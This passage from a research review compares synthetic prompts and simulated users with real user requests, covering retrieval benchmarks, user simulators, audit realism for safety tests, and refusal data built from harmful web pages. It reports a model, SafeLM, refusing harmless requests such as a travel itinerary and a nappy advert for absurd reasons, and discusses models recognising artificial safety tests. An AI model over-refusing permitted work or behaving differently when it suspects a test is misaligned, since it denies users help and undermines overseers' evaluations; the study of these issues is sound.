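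Kucia and Gawlik compared the two sets of questions on topic, length, the pages that held the answers, whether an answer existed, and how well retrieval worked. For the students' questions, the page and retrieval figures cover only the 165 that a page in the collection could answer.

| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share in the three most common categories | 37.3% | 59.0% |
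| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Share that the three most-used pages answer | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No single page has the answer | 0% | 49% |
| Right page among the top five results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

A typical generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote "Session end date?" or just "Timetable?" If you picked one question from each set at random, the generated one would be longer about 96% of the time, counting ties as half.

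The students' 165 questions clustered on a few pages, and the academic calendar alone answered a quarter of them. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions but only 8.3% of the generated ones, while thesis procedures came up five times as often in the generated questions as in the students'. Kucia and Gawlik also report that the generated questions drew on 165 pages and the students' on 53, but these counts exaggerate the difference because a larger set of questions will reach more pages. The share of questions answered by the three most-used pages is a fairer measure.

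Clustering makes the retrieval scores hard to interpret. Kucia and Gawlik calculated the score of a baseline that always returns the five most requested pages. The right page is among those five for 54.5% of the students' questions (a score of 0.545) and 23.3% of the generated ones (0.233). The best of the three retrieval systems also scored 0.545 on the students' questions. The baseline has the advantage of using data on which pages are popular, and it would never help a student who needed any other page. Still, a developer who saw only the score could not tell whether a system was matching pages to questions or mostly returning popular pages.

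The different mix of topics does not fully explain why retrieval worked less well on the students' questions. The systems scored lower on those questions in six of the seven largest categories that the two sets shared. The exception was class schedules, where a broad keyword easily matches the main schedule page.

On the generated questions, hybrid retrieval found the right page 89.6% of the time, compared with 84.9% for dense retrieval in the same software, so a developer who relied on those questions would have picked hybrid retrieval. On the students' questions, hybrid retrieval scored 52.7% and dense retrieval 54.5%. Kucia and Gawlik describe this as a reversal of the ranking, but the difference is only three questions out of 165. It is safer to conclude that hybrid retrieval lost its advantage, while still taking 2.70 seconds per question compared with 1.57 for dense retrieval.

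The 49% of students' questions without a matching page may matter most. Some needed personal information or live data, and others were too ambiguous to match to one page. Questions generated from documents always have an answer, so they cannot test whether a chatbot admits that it has none. They also leave out many of the questions students ask about popular topics. A single page could answer only 47% of the students' questions about class schedules and 30% of those about syllabi and electives.

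The students' questions are not quite real requests, since nobody had sent them to the chatbot. Kucia and Gawlik suggest that survey fatigue may have made the questions shorter. Students supplied between three and four questions each on average, so the 322 questions are not independent. One tool generated the other set with its default settings, and asking it for short questions about popular pages might have produced a closer match to the students' questions.

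### A Danish encyclopedia in regular use

*The Coverage Illusion* takes real queries from the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles, rather than from a survey. For the synthetic queries, GPT-5.2 wrote questions from articles, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each one both as a natural question and as a short keyword phrase.

The study examined how often retrieval requires a language model. In one method that uses a model, called HyDE, the model writes a hypothetical answer to the query, and the system searches for passages that resemble it. HyDE found at least one source for 86.4% of real queries, compared with 72.2% for hybrid retrieval, but it took 96 seconds per answer instead of 37.

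*The Coverage Illusion* reports that synthetic queries made help from a language model look necessary for over 90% of queries, while only 27.8% of real queries needed it, but these figures measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid retrieval found no source. By that measure, the synthetic figure would be between 21% and 38%, depending on the query set, a range that includes the real figure. The 90% seems closer to the share of synthetic queries for which the language-model methods found a source, which was 93% to 95%.

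A better comparison covers only the queries for which the choice of method clearly affected the answer. Among these, a method that used a language model was the best choice for 63% to 78% of the synthetic queries and 52% of the real ones. The difference remains, but it is much smaller than the one between 90% and 27.8%.

Relying on synthetic queries could still have led the researchers to choose the wrong system for the encyclopedia. They tested a system that tried hybrid retrieval first and used a language model only when retrieval found nothing. An automated judge scored its answers higher on average than those from always using HyDE on real queries (4.08 versus 3.94 out of 5), but lower on synthetic keyword queries (4.47 versus 4.61). It also did slightly worse than HyDE on the original GPT-5.2 questions and about the same on the natural-sounding rewrites.

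The researchers attribute this to the form of the queries. Real queries average about 7 words and often just name a topic, such as "human anatomy", which keyword search can match to an article. They describe the synthetic queries as averaging 10 to 20 words, with a broader vocabulary that overlaps less with the articles. But length cannot be the main cause, because HyDE's lead over hybrid retrieval was 14.2 percentage points on real queries and 32.9 on the synthetic keyword queries, which are slightly shorter.

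The content of the queries is a more likely cause. GPT-5.2 was told to write questions of various types, such as comparisons and causes, that test whether the system can combine several sections of an article. It wrote one about how impressionism differs from earlier European painting. Rewriting that question as "impressionism French painting 19th-century style" makes it shorter, but doesn't turn it into the kind of simple lookup that many users wanted. GPT-5.2 was also told not to hint at the answer, which probably reduced the queries' overlap with the articles. It had received real queries as examples of style, so showing a model real requests doesn't guarantee that it will write realistic ones.

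The 27.8% also depends on a lenient standard, under which hybrid retrieval counts as sufficient if it returns any source at all. If the sources must score at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, hybrid retrieval fails on 43.1% of real queries and HyDE on 27.5%.

The two 2026 studies found different effects of keyword search on real questions. In the Warsaw study, adding it to dense retrieval helped with the generated questions but not with the students'. In the Danish system, it raised the share of real queries with a source from 62.6% to 72.2%, possibly because an encyclopedia has articles named after the things people look up. The direction of the error in results from generated questions depends on the collection and on the instructions to the generator, so developers can't apply a standard correction.

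Rankings of whole systems may be more reliable. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared 51 real queries with 31 model-written ones, using systems that research teams had entered in a 2023 search competition. The systems tended to score higher on the synthetic queries, but their order changed less than their scores. Systems built on GPT models did particularly well on queries that GPT-4 had written. The sample is small, but the result agrees with Sheahan and Carroll's finding that artificial conversations can produce correct rankings of models.

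### When people see the answer first

Unlike people's questions, the generated questions in both 2026 studies came from a machine that had the document as input. Two older datasets help separate the effect of machine authorship from the effect of having the document, because people wrote the questions in both datasets.

For SQuAD (2016), crowdworkers read a Wikipedia paragraph and wrote up to five questions about it. They were encouraged to use their own words and could not copy and paste from the paragraph. Natural Questions, by contrast, consists of queries that people had typed into Google. Annotators then looked for the answer in a Wikipedia page from the top five search results.

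SQuAD's question writers borrowed words from the text despite these precautions. In *ReQA*, Ahmad, Constant and colleagues (2019) found that on average 31.7% of the words in a SQuAD question also appear in the sentence containing the answer, compared with 24.3% for Natural Questions. Common words such as "the" probably hide part of the difference. Clark and colleagues left out the 100 most common words and counted how many of the others a question shared with the text around its answer. English questions taken from SQuAD shared 1.52 words on average, compared with 0.38 for questions from TyDi QA, whose writers had not seen the answer.

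Question writers who can see the passage may also write questions that are too vague. Ahmad and colleagues give the SQuAD example "What instrument did he mostly compose for?", which makes sense only to someone looking at the article on Chopin.

Almost all SQuAD questions have an answer. When additional workers tried to answer the questions in its development and test sets, 2.6% were marked unanswerable by at least one of them. For half of the English questions in TyDi QA, no passage in the article gave an answer, which is close to the 49% in Warsaw. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the figure depends on how much the collection covers. But the contrast with SQuAD suggests that unanswerable questions are missing mainly because the question writer, whether a person or a machine, starts from the text.

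Keyword search also works better when the question's writer has seen the passage. Karpukhin and colleagues measured how often the answer appeared in the top 20 passages retrieved. Their results for TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, help separate the effect of knowing the answer from the effect of seeing the passage.

| | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writer knew the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
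| Writer saw the passage | Yes | No | No |
| Keyword search | 68.8% | 66.9% | 59.1% |
| Dense retrieval | 63.2% | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Dense retrieval clearly outperformed keyword search on trivia questions, so seeing the passage appears to shape a question more than knowing the answer does. However, *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* reports that keyword search did slightly better than an earlier dense retriever on TriviaQA. SQuAD's roughly 100,000 questions also come from only 536 articles, which Karpukhin and colleagues suggest is another reason dense retrieval did poorly there.

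Developers can make generated questions borrow fewer words from their source documents. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) describes generated questions that were filtered for copied phrases and then paraphrased. Keyword search rarely ranked the right passage first for these questions, and the same was true for a set of questions written by people. But such filters don't address which topics the questions cover or whether they have answers.

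### Training on one kind of question and testing on the other

*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) trained copies of the language model BERT on different datasets and tested each copy on all the datasets. It scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

| | Tested on SQuAD | Tested on Natural Questions |
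| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on SQuAD | 75.6 | 48.7 |
| Trained on Natural Questions | 53.5 | 73.5 |

The loss in performance is large, and it is similar whether models are trained on real search queries and tested on SQuAD or the other way around. The datasets also differ in ways other than how people came up with the questions, so the wording can't explain the whole loss.

Transfer was much better in other experiments. Clark and colleagues found that a model trained on SQuAD scored 73.4 on English questions from TyDi QA, compared with 76.8 for one trained on TyDi QA. They conclude that SQuAD-style questions have very limited value for training, which seems too strong given a difference of 3.4 points in English. In *Beat the AI* (2020), a model trained on questions that people had written about a given passage scored up to 69.8 on a filtered version of Natural Questions.

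Unanswerable questions may explain part of the disagreement. Sen and Saffari included them in every dataset, while Clark and colleagues removed them for this test. A model could learn to find answers equally well from either kind of question, yet learn unreliable signs that a question has no answer. For example, Sen and Saffari found that when an unanswerable question shared more words with the passage, fewer of their models recognised that it had no answer.

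This result has the clearest parallel to refusal training, where a model could also come to rely on the vocabulary of harmful texts when deciding whether to answer.

### From search queries to chat requests

Search queries differ from chat requests, and generated questions or prompts can be either longer or shorter than the ones people write. Gemini Notebook's questions were more than twice as long as the students', but the inferred prompts in Humpback's final data were shorter on average than the user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. A developer who shortened inferred prompts because of the Warsaw study would probably make them less like chat requests.

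The bias towards answerable questions is more likely to carry over, because it comes from writing questions from a text rather than from the habits of people using a search box. Chat requests also include many things that retrieval tests barely cover, such as creative writing, pasted documents and follow-up messages.

Neither 2026 study tested refusals of harmful requests, and people are unlikely to send many such requests to an encyclopedia or a student information service. A chatbot should decline some of the students' questions, but only because its collection lacks the answers, and adding the missing pages would fix that. A model may be able to answer a harmful request, but whether it should depends on what someone could do with the answer.

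## Prompt generators and user simulators compared with real users

Researchers who build prompt generators and user simulators usually start from a real conversation. One model summarises what the person wanted, and a second model turns the summary back into messages. For example, the summary might be "The user wants to remove limescale from a kettle." The second model must choose the wording, the amount of detail and, if it simulates a whole conversation, the follow-up messages.

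Simulating a user is easier than inferring a prompt from a response, because a simulator starts with the user's real purpose, while a backward model has to infer both the purpose and the wording. The mix of purposes across a simulated collection therefore matches the real one, and most of the remaining difference is in the form of the messages. Inferred prompts probably differ from real ones in form too, because similar models write them, and they also have errors in content.

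### Twenty-four simulators

Mehri and colleagues tested 24 simulators on 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. Two were models trained to imitate people. The other 22 were general-purpose models instructed to act like a user and told that users make typos, are lazy about typing and split information across messages. All the simulators talked to the same assistant, Qwen3.5-122B.

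Qwen3.5-122B also described how the user behaved in each real or simulated conversation, without mentioning the topic. Four of the six facets it covered were how users made requests, responded to the assistant, gave context and communicated. The other two were standard schemes for labelling what a message does, such as asking, rejecting or thanking. Mehri and colleagues turned the descriptions into vectors, grouped them into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from real users.

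| | Coding | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| UserLM-8b (trained on WildChat) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best simulator for coding and UserLM-8b was the best for writing, while Qwen3.5-2B was the worst for both. With 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations on each side, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.025, so the two groups of real users were practically identical by this measure.

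The scores seem to use natural logarithms, which would make the maximum 0.69. If so, a divergence of 0.246 means at least 35% of the simulated conversations would have to move to other clusters to match the real ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing, the figure is at least 67%.

Mehri and colleagues advise caution in interpreting UserLM-8b's results because its training data overlap with their test conversations. The other trained simulator, humanlm-opinion, scored 0.247 on coding, nearly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but an unremarkable 0.531 on writing.

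Some facets were much harder to imitate than others. These are the results for coding:

| Facet | Other real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.229 |
| Context | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.242 |
| Responses to the assistant | 0.032 | 0.279 | 0.408 |
| Function of each message (first scheme) | 0.026 | 0.425 | 0.431 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.550 | 0.356 |
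| Function of each message (second scheme) | 0.321 | 0.676 | 0.505 |

The last row is hard to interpret because even two groups of real users differed greatly on it. The clearest failure is in communication style. Gemini 3.1 Pro's messages were too friendly and grateful, and it rarely reproduced the terse messages of people who treat the assistant as a tool. UserLM-8b was closer than Gemini to real users in style, but further from them in what it requested.

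The requests facet matters most for refusals because it covers how explicit a request is and how much it specifies. The gap on this facet is encouragingly small, but only for coding. On writing, Gemini 3.1 Pro's divergence on this facet was 0.354.

Some of the overall gap may come from a difference in assistants. The real users talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a newer model, which could have changed how the conversations went. Comparing the two groups of real users does not reveal this effect, because both groups used the older models.

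### Why raw text made the gap look small

When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw coding conversations instead of the descriptions, the divergences fell to between 0.04 and 0.17. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.246 to 0.059. The researchers attribute the low figures to overlap in words and meaning, which hides differences in behaviour.

The experiment's design makes this overlap almost inevitable. Vectors made from raw text mostly reflect the topic, and each simulated conversation has the same topic as a real one because the simulator was given the real conversation's goal. A low score therefore mainly shows that the simulators followed their instructions.

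On writing, however, the raw conversations were between 0.28 and 0.43 apart, a sizable gap. This is possibly because people who want help with writing often paste in a draft or a detailed premise, which a short summary of their goal leaves out.

The two measures can also rank simulators differently. UserLM-8b had the largest divergence of the 24 simulators on raw coding text, but it was the hardest to detect when Mehri and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real from simulated users by their behaviour. The classifier was right 90.9% of the time for UserLM-8b on coding, and up to 99.6% for other simulators.

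A developer who checks inferred prompts with a standard text-embedding model could therefore get a reassuring score just because the topics match. Comparing descriptions of behaviour avoids this problem, but the result depends on what the describing model includes and may reflect differences that have no effect on refusals, such as saying thank you. Reporting both measures would be sensible, along with the score for two groups of real users compared with each other.

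### Base models and chat models as users

A base model has only been pretrained, while a chat model has also been trained to act as an assistant. Several experiments suggest that this further training makes a model worse at imitating users.

*Flipping the Dialogue* introduces UserLM-8b, a Llama 3 base model trained on 343,951 WildChat conversations to write the user's next message from a short summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. The paper also reports perplexity (lower is better) on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. Versions trained from base models scored 7.42 at 8 billion parameters and 10.33 at 1 billion. Versions trained from chat models scored 27.25 at 8 billion and 18.45 at 1 billion, so the larger model was worse.

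Base models may lack this advantage until they are trained on user messages. Before that training, the base models had higher perplexities than the chat models of the same size, perhaps because they were unfamiliar with the chat format. Mehri and colleagues found a small advantage without such training, but for only one pair of models. On writing, Qwen3.5-4B had a divergence of 0.557 as a base model and 0.609 as a chat model.

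In *Flipping the Dialogue*, an AI-text detector also scored opening messages on how likely they were to be human-written. Real messages averaged 90%, UserLM-8b's 80%, and those from chat models instructed to act like users between 0% and 3%. Such detectors look mainly for the style of assistants, so the 80% score shows that UserLM-8b avoids that style, but not necessarily that it writes like a person.

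A chat model may still have some idea of how users write. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations from both the user's and the assistant's perspective, and used the difference between its internal activations in the two roles to find a "user" direction. Pushing the activations in this direction raised the model's score for user-like wording from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. When playing a user who needed help with flat-pack furniture, the unmodified model wrote a long sentence about reviewing the manual and organising the parts, while the modified one began, "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture." But the push also exaggerated the behaviour that simulators had been told to show, which could make different users harder to tell apart.

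Better instructions may not be enough to make simulated users write like real ones. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a simulated search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. It also reports that changing the model's weights closed a gap that changing the prompt could not.

### Private copies of real requests

Yu and colleagues had trained base models on real requests in 2024 for a different reason. They wanted to give synthetic requests to the people companies pay to read users' messages and write or rate answers, because real messages can contain medical reports or details of someone's employer.

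Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M with differential privacy, which caps each message's influence during training and adds random noise so that no single message can affect the result much. The model then wrote a million new requests without being given a topic or goal, so it had to reproduce the mix of topics as well as the wording.

The noise made the requests less realistic, but filtering them to match the clusters in the real data made up for much of the loss. Filtered requests made under a strict privacy setting were better training data than unfiltered ones made under a looser setting. The model trained on the filtered requests won 65.6% of comparisons with a baseline, and the model trained on the unfiltered ones won 62.7% against the same baseline.

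Filtering also raised the MAUVE score from 0.912 to 0.975 under the looser setting, but this is partly circular because the filter and the score used vectors from the same embedding model. A version of MAUVE based on single words, which is a more independent check, rose only from 0.942 to 0.961. Both versions could still miss the differences in behaviour that Mehri and colleagues found.

Training on synthetic requests produced a better model than training on real ones when both had to protect privacy. A model trained with privacy-protecting noise on the real requests and their answers won 60.7% of comparisons, while one trained normally on filtered synthetic requests won 67.8%. Yu and colleagues think this is because the answers are long and adding noise to them hurts the model. Synthetic requests that are already private need no further noise.

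The method is less suitable for rare harmful requests. Differential privacy is designed to limit how much a model learns from one person's message. The filter also adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the count of real requests in each cluster. This noise is small for an average cluster of 180 requests, but it could easily hide a cluster of five.

### Synthetic data can make a simulator look successful

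In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, the Stanford researchers Wu and Khatua describe spending a month trying to avoid collecting real data. Their simulators replied to Reddit posts, so the results are about comments rather than requests to a chatbot.

A chat model gave a balanced answer to a post about whether social media and politics are ruining people's lives. With better instructions, it took a side but gave much the same reasons each time. Real people also mocked the post or explained why Reddit was becoming more political.

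Wu and Khatua then trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same algorithm and computing power. The reward measured how similar each generated reply was to the one in the data. It rose steadily in training on synthetic replies but barely moved in training on real ones, so a developer with only synthetic data would have concluded that the method worked.

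To explain the difference, they measured how well Qwen3-8B could predict the replies. It predicted GPT-4o-mini's replies about as well as its own, even though a different company made GPT-4o-mini. Human replies were harder to predict and much more varied.

The second model may have learned something about people even though its reward stayed flat. One person might mock a post and another agree with it, so a realistic reply may look nothing like the one it is compared with. Wu and Khatua don't report how the model trained on synthetic replies performed on real ones. Their experiment is better evidence against testing simulators on synthetic data than against training on it.

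### Realistic messages in unrealistic conversations

If generated prompts are realistic enough, they might also make safety tests harder to recognise. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried this in *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*. They took opening messages from WildChat, had Claude Haiku 4.5 describe each one, and trained base models to turn the descriptions back into messages. For a message that began "Make questions in tagalog about padrino system", the description included a user who wanted discussion questions in a language other than English on a culturally specific topic.

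They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, and gave a third, Llama 3.1 405B, many examples in its prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 then tried to pick the real message from pairs containing one real and one generated message. It mistook messages from all three base models for real ones much more often than it did Haiku's, even when Haiku was also given many examples. This supports the case for base models, but Haiku differs from them in more than its training as an assistant, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

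The generators wrote less realistic messages and matched the descriptions less often when tested on 45 coding requests that one of the researchers had sent to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The fine-tuned DeepSeek model performed best, and the model that had only seen examples in its prompt performed poorly. The sample is small and comes from one person, but it suggests that a generator trained on WildChat may not imitate users of a different product well.

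The researchers then added the Llama 405B generator to Petri, Anthropic's tool for artificial test conversations, in which an AI auditor plays the user. The generator let the auditor describe the message it wanted and choose from several versions. The tests covered five scenarios about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. For comparison, the researchers used 25 WildChat conversations with people in strange or vulnerable situations.

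With the generator, a judge mistook the test's first message for the real one in 47% of comparisons, up from 23%. Random guessing would give 50%. But whole conversations became no more realistic.

The judge's written reasoning helps explain why. Unrealistic user behaviour was a reason for suspicion in 21% of cases without the generator and 7% with it. The judge still flagged conversations for following too neat a story, whereas a real person in crisis seldom escalates in tidy stages over 30 messages. It also still flagged the subject for looking like a test of harmful content.

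The objection about harmful content is less reliable than the one about neat stories. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited harmful content but rarely cited a neat story. A model may therefore classify harmful requests as artificial even when a person wrote them, and better wording would not change that.

The messages may also be easier to recognise as artificial than the 47% figure suggests. Menon's *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* tested the same kind of comparison on whole coding conversations, using the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Artificial conversations won 30 to 43 percentage points more often when they came second in the pair. With the order balanced, they won 28% to 45% of comparisons. When the judge scored conversations one at a time, no artificial one scored higher than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. The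 rise from 23% to 47% is probably still real, because such biases should affect both figures.

Real material can improve more than the wording of a test. Anthropic later gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts to copy or adapt, which are the instructions developers give a model before a conversation starts. This made tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) more realistic as a whole.

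### What real prompts repair and what they leave

Training on real prompts mostly fixes the style. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The two GPT models in the table were told to act like "a human user". The last two rows give the total variation distance from real users, multiplied by 100.

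| | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words per conversation | 150 | 90 | 418 | 659 |
| Rate of language errors | 9.2 | 10.8 | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 59.0 | 21.4 | 112.4 | 153.4 |
| Distance in feedback to the assistant | | 6.7 | 45.4 | 27.5 |
| Distance in personal details revealed | | 22.7 | 49.6 | 58.0 |

UserLM-8b was much closer to real users in its feedback and in how much it revealed about itself, though it had an advantage because some of the conversations came from WildChat. Its vocabulary was too narrow. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues followed its developers' advice and rejected messages shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. That rule also excludes the long pasted documents common in WildChat.

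UserLM-8b also failed to reproduce differences between topics. Real users expressed sadness more often when they wanted a song or poem than when they wanted a brand name, but UserLM-8b did not. In conversations about job applications, it left out the former clients and colleagues whom real applicants mention. A short summary of the user's goal doesn't contain these details, so the simulator would have to invent them.

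A more realistic simulated user can change the result of a test. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of maths and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The lower figure may be closer to GPT-4o's success rate with real users, but no real users attempted the same tasks. UserLM-8b also added its own demands in 43.8% of conversations, and some of those demands may have made the tasks harder than a real user would have.

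Developers can also use real conversations without training on them. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) extracted a list of behaviours from 600 WildChat coding conversations and recorded how often they occurred together. They then gave the simulator a different combination of behaviours for each conversation. This reduced GPT-5.5's divergence, measured with Mehri and colleagues' method, from 0.517 to 0.309, while invented personas slightly increased it, to 0.537. A single instruction to act like a person tends to produce the same person every time, and a list of personas doesn't specify how often each kind of behaviour should occur. The improvement may be smaller for wording, since both this approach and the test use descriptions of behaviour.

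For refusal training, a developer could have one model infer a request from a harmful web page and a generator like these phrase it as a WildChat user might. The prompts would probably sound more like real requests, but their purposes would still come from the pages. If the model inferred only would-be attackers, the data would include no worried parents or content moderators, however natural the wording. The generator would also have few real harmful requests to learn from, apart from sexual ones.

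## Safety data built backwards from harmful or sensitive text

Maini and colleagues took much less care over phrasing when they built RefuseWeb, a refusal dataset based on harmful web pages. They had a model turn each page into a dialogue, and they don't report checking whether the requests sounded like real ones. A group at IBM also inferred questions from existing text, but used a model's answers to those questions to train a detector of health advice.

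### From a harmful page to a refusal

The pages came from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Maini and colleagues had two classifiers rate each page from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and kept the higher rating. Pages rated 4 or 5 went into RefuseWeb.

The scale measures whether a text suits a general audience, not whether an assistant should refuse a request about it. A rating of 4 covers strong profanity, conspiracy theories, and detailed medical or financial advice that could do harm. The scoring instructions give a 4 to a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government. Many people could have harmless questions about a page containing such text.

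Keeping the higher rating also lets in some harmless pages. Maini and colleagues accepted this because they cared most about catching harmful text. One model they tried and rejected gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and possible radiation exposure. If a page like this gets in, the next step still turns it into a refusal, because the instructions allow no other outcome.

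Only one of the six guidelines in those instructions describes the request. The user should make "a request containing problematic elements from the original text", in a category such as hacking, fraud, harassment or privacy. Most of the other guidelines cover the refusal, in which the assistant should decline politely, explain what is wrong with the request, and offer an alternative where appropriate.

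The instructions don't describe how people write to chatbots, how much they explain or whether they reveal their purpose, and they include no real requests as examples. They also don't require a request that the page would answer, which is what Humpback's backward model was meant to produce. A racist rant could therefore lead to a request for a similar rant, for a joke, or for help harassing a neighbour. This freedom might add variety, but the wording depends on what the model has learned about how harmful requests sound.

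In an invented example, someone boasts on a web page about copying bank cards at petrol pumps. A model following the instructions might write, "Can you show me how to put a card skimmer on a petrol pump so I can steal people's details?", because the instructions favour requests that announce a crime. A real thief might ask only about the dimensions of a card slot. A driver whose card has been copied might type "how do they get ur card number at the pump". The driver's question covers mostly the same subject as the model's request, but RefuseWeb has no examples in which the assistant answers.

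Maini and colleagues replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names, or with roles such as student and teacher, to add "diversity and realism". This might help refusals carry over to different conversation formats, but it doesn't change the wording of the requests.

They also had a model rewrite the dialogues as educational articles about the ethical principle involved. This moral education data leaves out the exchange between user and assistant, so the wording of the inferred request should matter less there.

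### What the refusals added

Maini and colleagues tested the data by pretraining 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. The table shows the rate of harmful compliance as they added each kind of data.

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance | Change from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw web data | 38.8% | |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Rephrased pages rated 1 to 3 added | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
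| RefuseWeb added | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

Training on only the safest pages made the model less safe, possibly because it had never learned to recognise harmful material. Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain, but by their figures it brought the smallest gain of the three additions. Their headline result of 8.4% also depends on a tag that marks harmful text during pretraining.

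The drop of 8.5 points is decent evidence that RefuseWeb does something useful, but it is less clear what, because every model received other safety data after pretraining. Maini and colleagues trained them all to follow instructions, using ordinary conversations plus two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. They describe harmful compliance at that point as near zero for all the models. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and this harmless training weakened the refusals. (They also say that it nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate of harmful compliance, which would put the rate before fine-tuning at about 10%, not near zero.) The figures in the table come from after this fine-tuning.

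The experiment therefore measures how well a model retains refusals through unrelated training, not whether RefuseWeb alone could teach it to refuse. WildJailbreak builds on jailbreaks that real users had tried, so it may have supplied some of the variety that RefuseWeb lacks. RefuseWeb may have helped the model retain refusals it learned from other data.

Maini and colleagues also tested the models before any of this later training, which avoids the problem. The standard model complied with 44% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained one with 11%. However, the gap reflects all the changes to pretraining combined. They also had to rewrite the requests as unfinished texts for the models to continue, which made the requests even less like chat messages.

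The trained models were tested on requests from the benchmarks HarmBench, TDC, JailbreakBench and AdvBench. Such benchmarks mostly contain direct requests, which state the harmful aim openly. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) class direct requests as the easiest to defend against, because safety datasets contain similar examples. RefuseWeb's requests are probably direct too, given the instructions used to generate them. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about how the models handle indirect requests, such as the thief's request for dimensions alone.

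Maini and colleagues also didn't train a model on a version of RefuseWeb with the same refusals but different requests, so we can't tell how much of the 8.5 points came from the inferred requests and how much from the explanations in the refusals.

### When to introduce the data

Five of the same researchers later studied the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained on safe pages only until they introduced a mixture that included the rephrased pages, RefuseWeb and moral education. They introduced it at the start, after 20% or 60% of the 600-billion-token run, or never.

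The best time to introduce the safety data depended on how the model generated its answers. With standard sampling, models were safest before the maths fine-tuning if the safety data was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After the maths fine-tuning, introducing it at about 20% was best.

A method called SafeBeam worked best with the data included from the beginning. It develops several candidate answers in parallel and, at each step, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag for harmful text. This only works if the model has learned to connect the tag with harmful content, and longer exposure probably strengthens that connection.

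Sam and colleagues suggest that delaying safety data helps with standard sampling because the data may teach shallow rules if it comes before the model has a good grasp of language. If they are right, unrealistic requests could do more damage early in pretraining, when a model can learn little from a request beyond its vocabulary. That inference is speculation, since the researchers used the same requests throughout.

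A model that switches later also sees less safety data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues note that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. The harmful requests came from the same four benchmarks, and the different kinds of safety data were introduced together, so the results don't show RefuseWeb's separate effect.

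### Does the model refuse too much?

Maini and colleagues tested over-refusal on 300 harmless requests from PHTest that look harmful. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into helpful, unhelpful, partial refusal and full refusal. Maini and colleagues concluded that safety pretraining did not seem to increase over-refusal, although they concede a modest effect in their introduction. PHTest's requests are also machine-generated, so the test does not show how the model treats harmless requests from real users.

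Li, Tang and colleagues examined the finished model, SafeLM, and found that it refused requests that don't look harmful. When asked for a Shakespearean itinerary, without commas, for a trip to Japan, it replied that the style was culturally inappropriate for such a trip. It also refused a request for an advertisement for a comfortable nappy, in a particular data format, replying that it couldn't help promote products, especially products for children.

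These two examples show that SafeLM can refuse for absurd reasons, but not how often it does so. Li, Tang and colleagues chose them to illustrate a fault in a competing method. They attribute both requests to Alpaca, but the formatting rules suggest that the requests came from IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions. Real users planning a holiday would rarely set a rule like the ban on commas.

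In a sampled test on 300 Alpaca requests, SafeLM scored 88.7% for helpfulness, compared with 93.7% for the baseline, a model of the same size without safety pretraining. The difference is 15 requests, slightly more than chance would normally produce. SafeLM refused at most 34 of the 300 requests, the number of its answers that did not count as helpful. About one in nine would be a high refusal rate for ordinary requests, but the baseline could also have refused up to 19.

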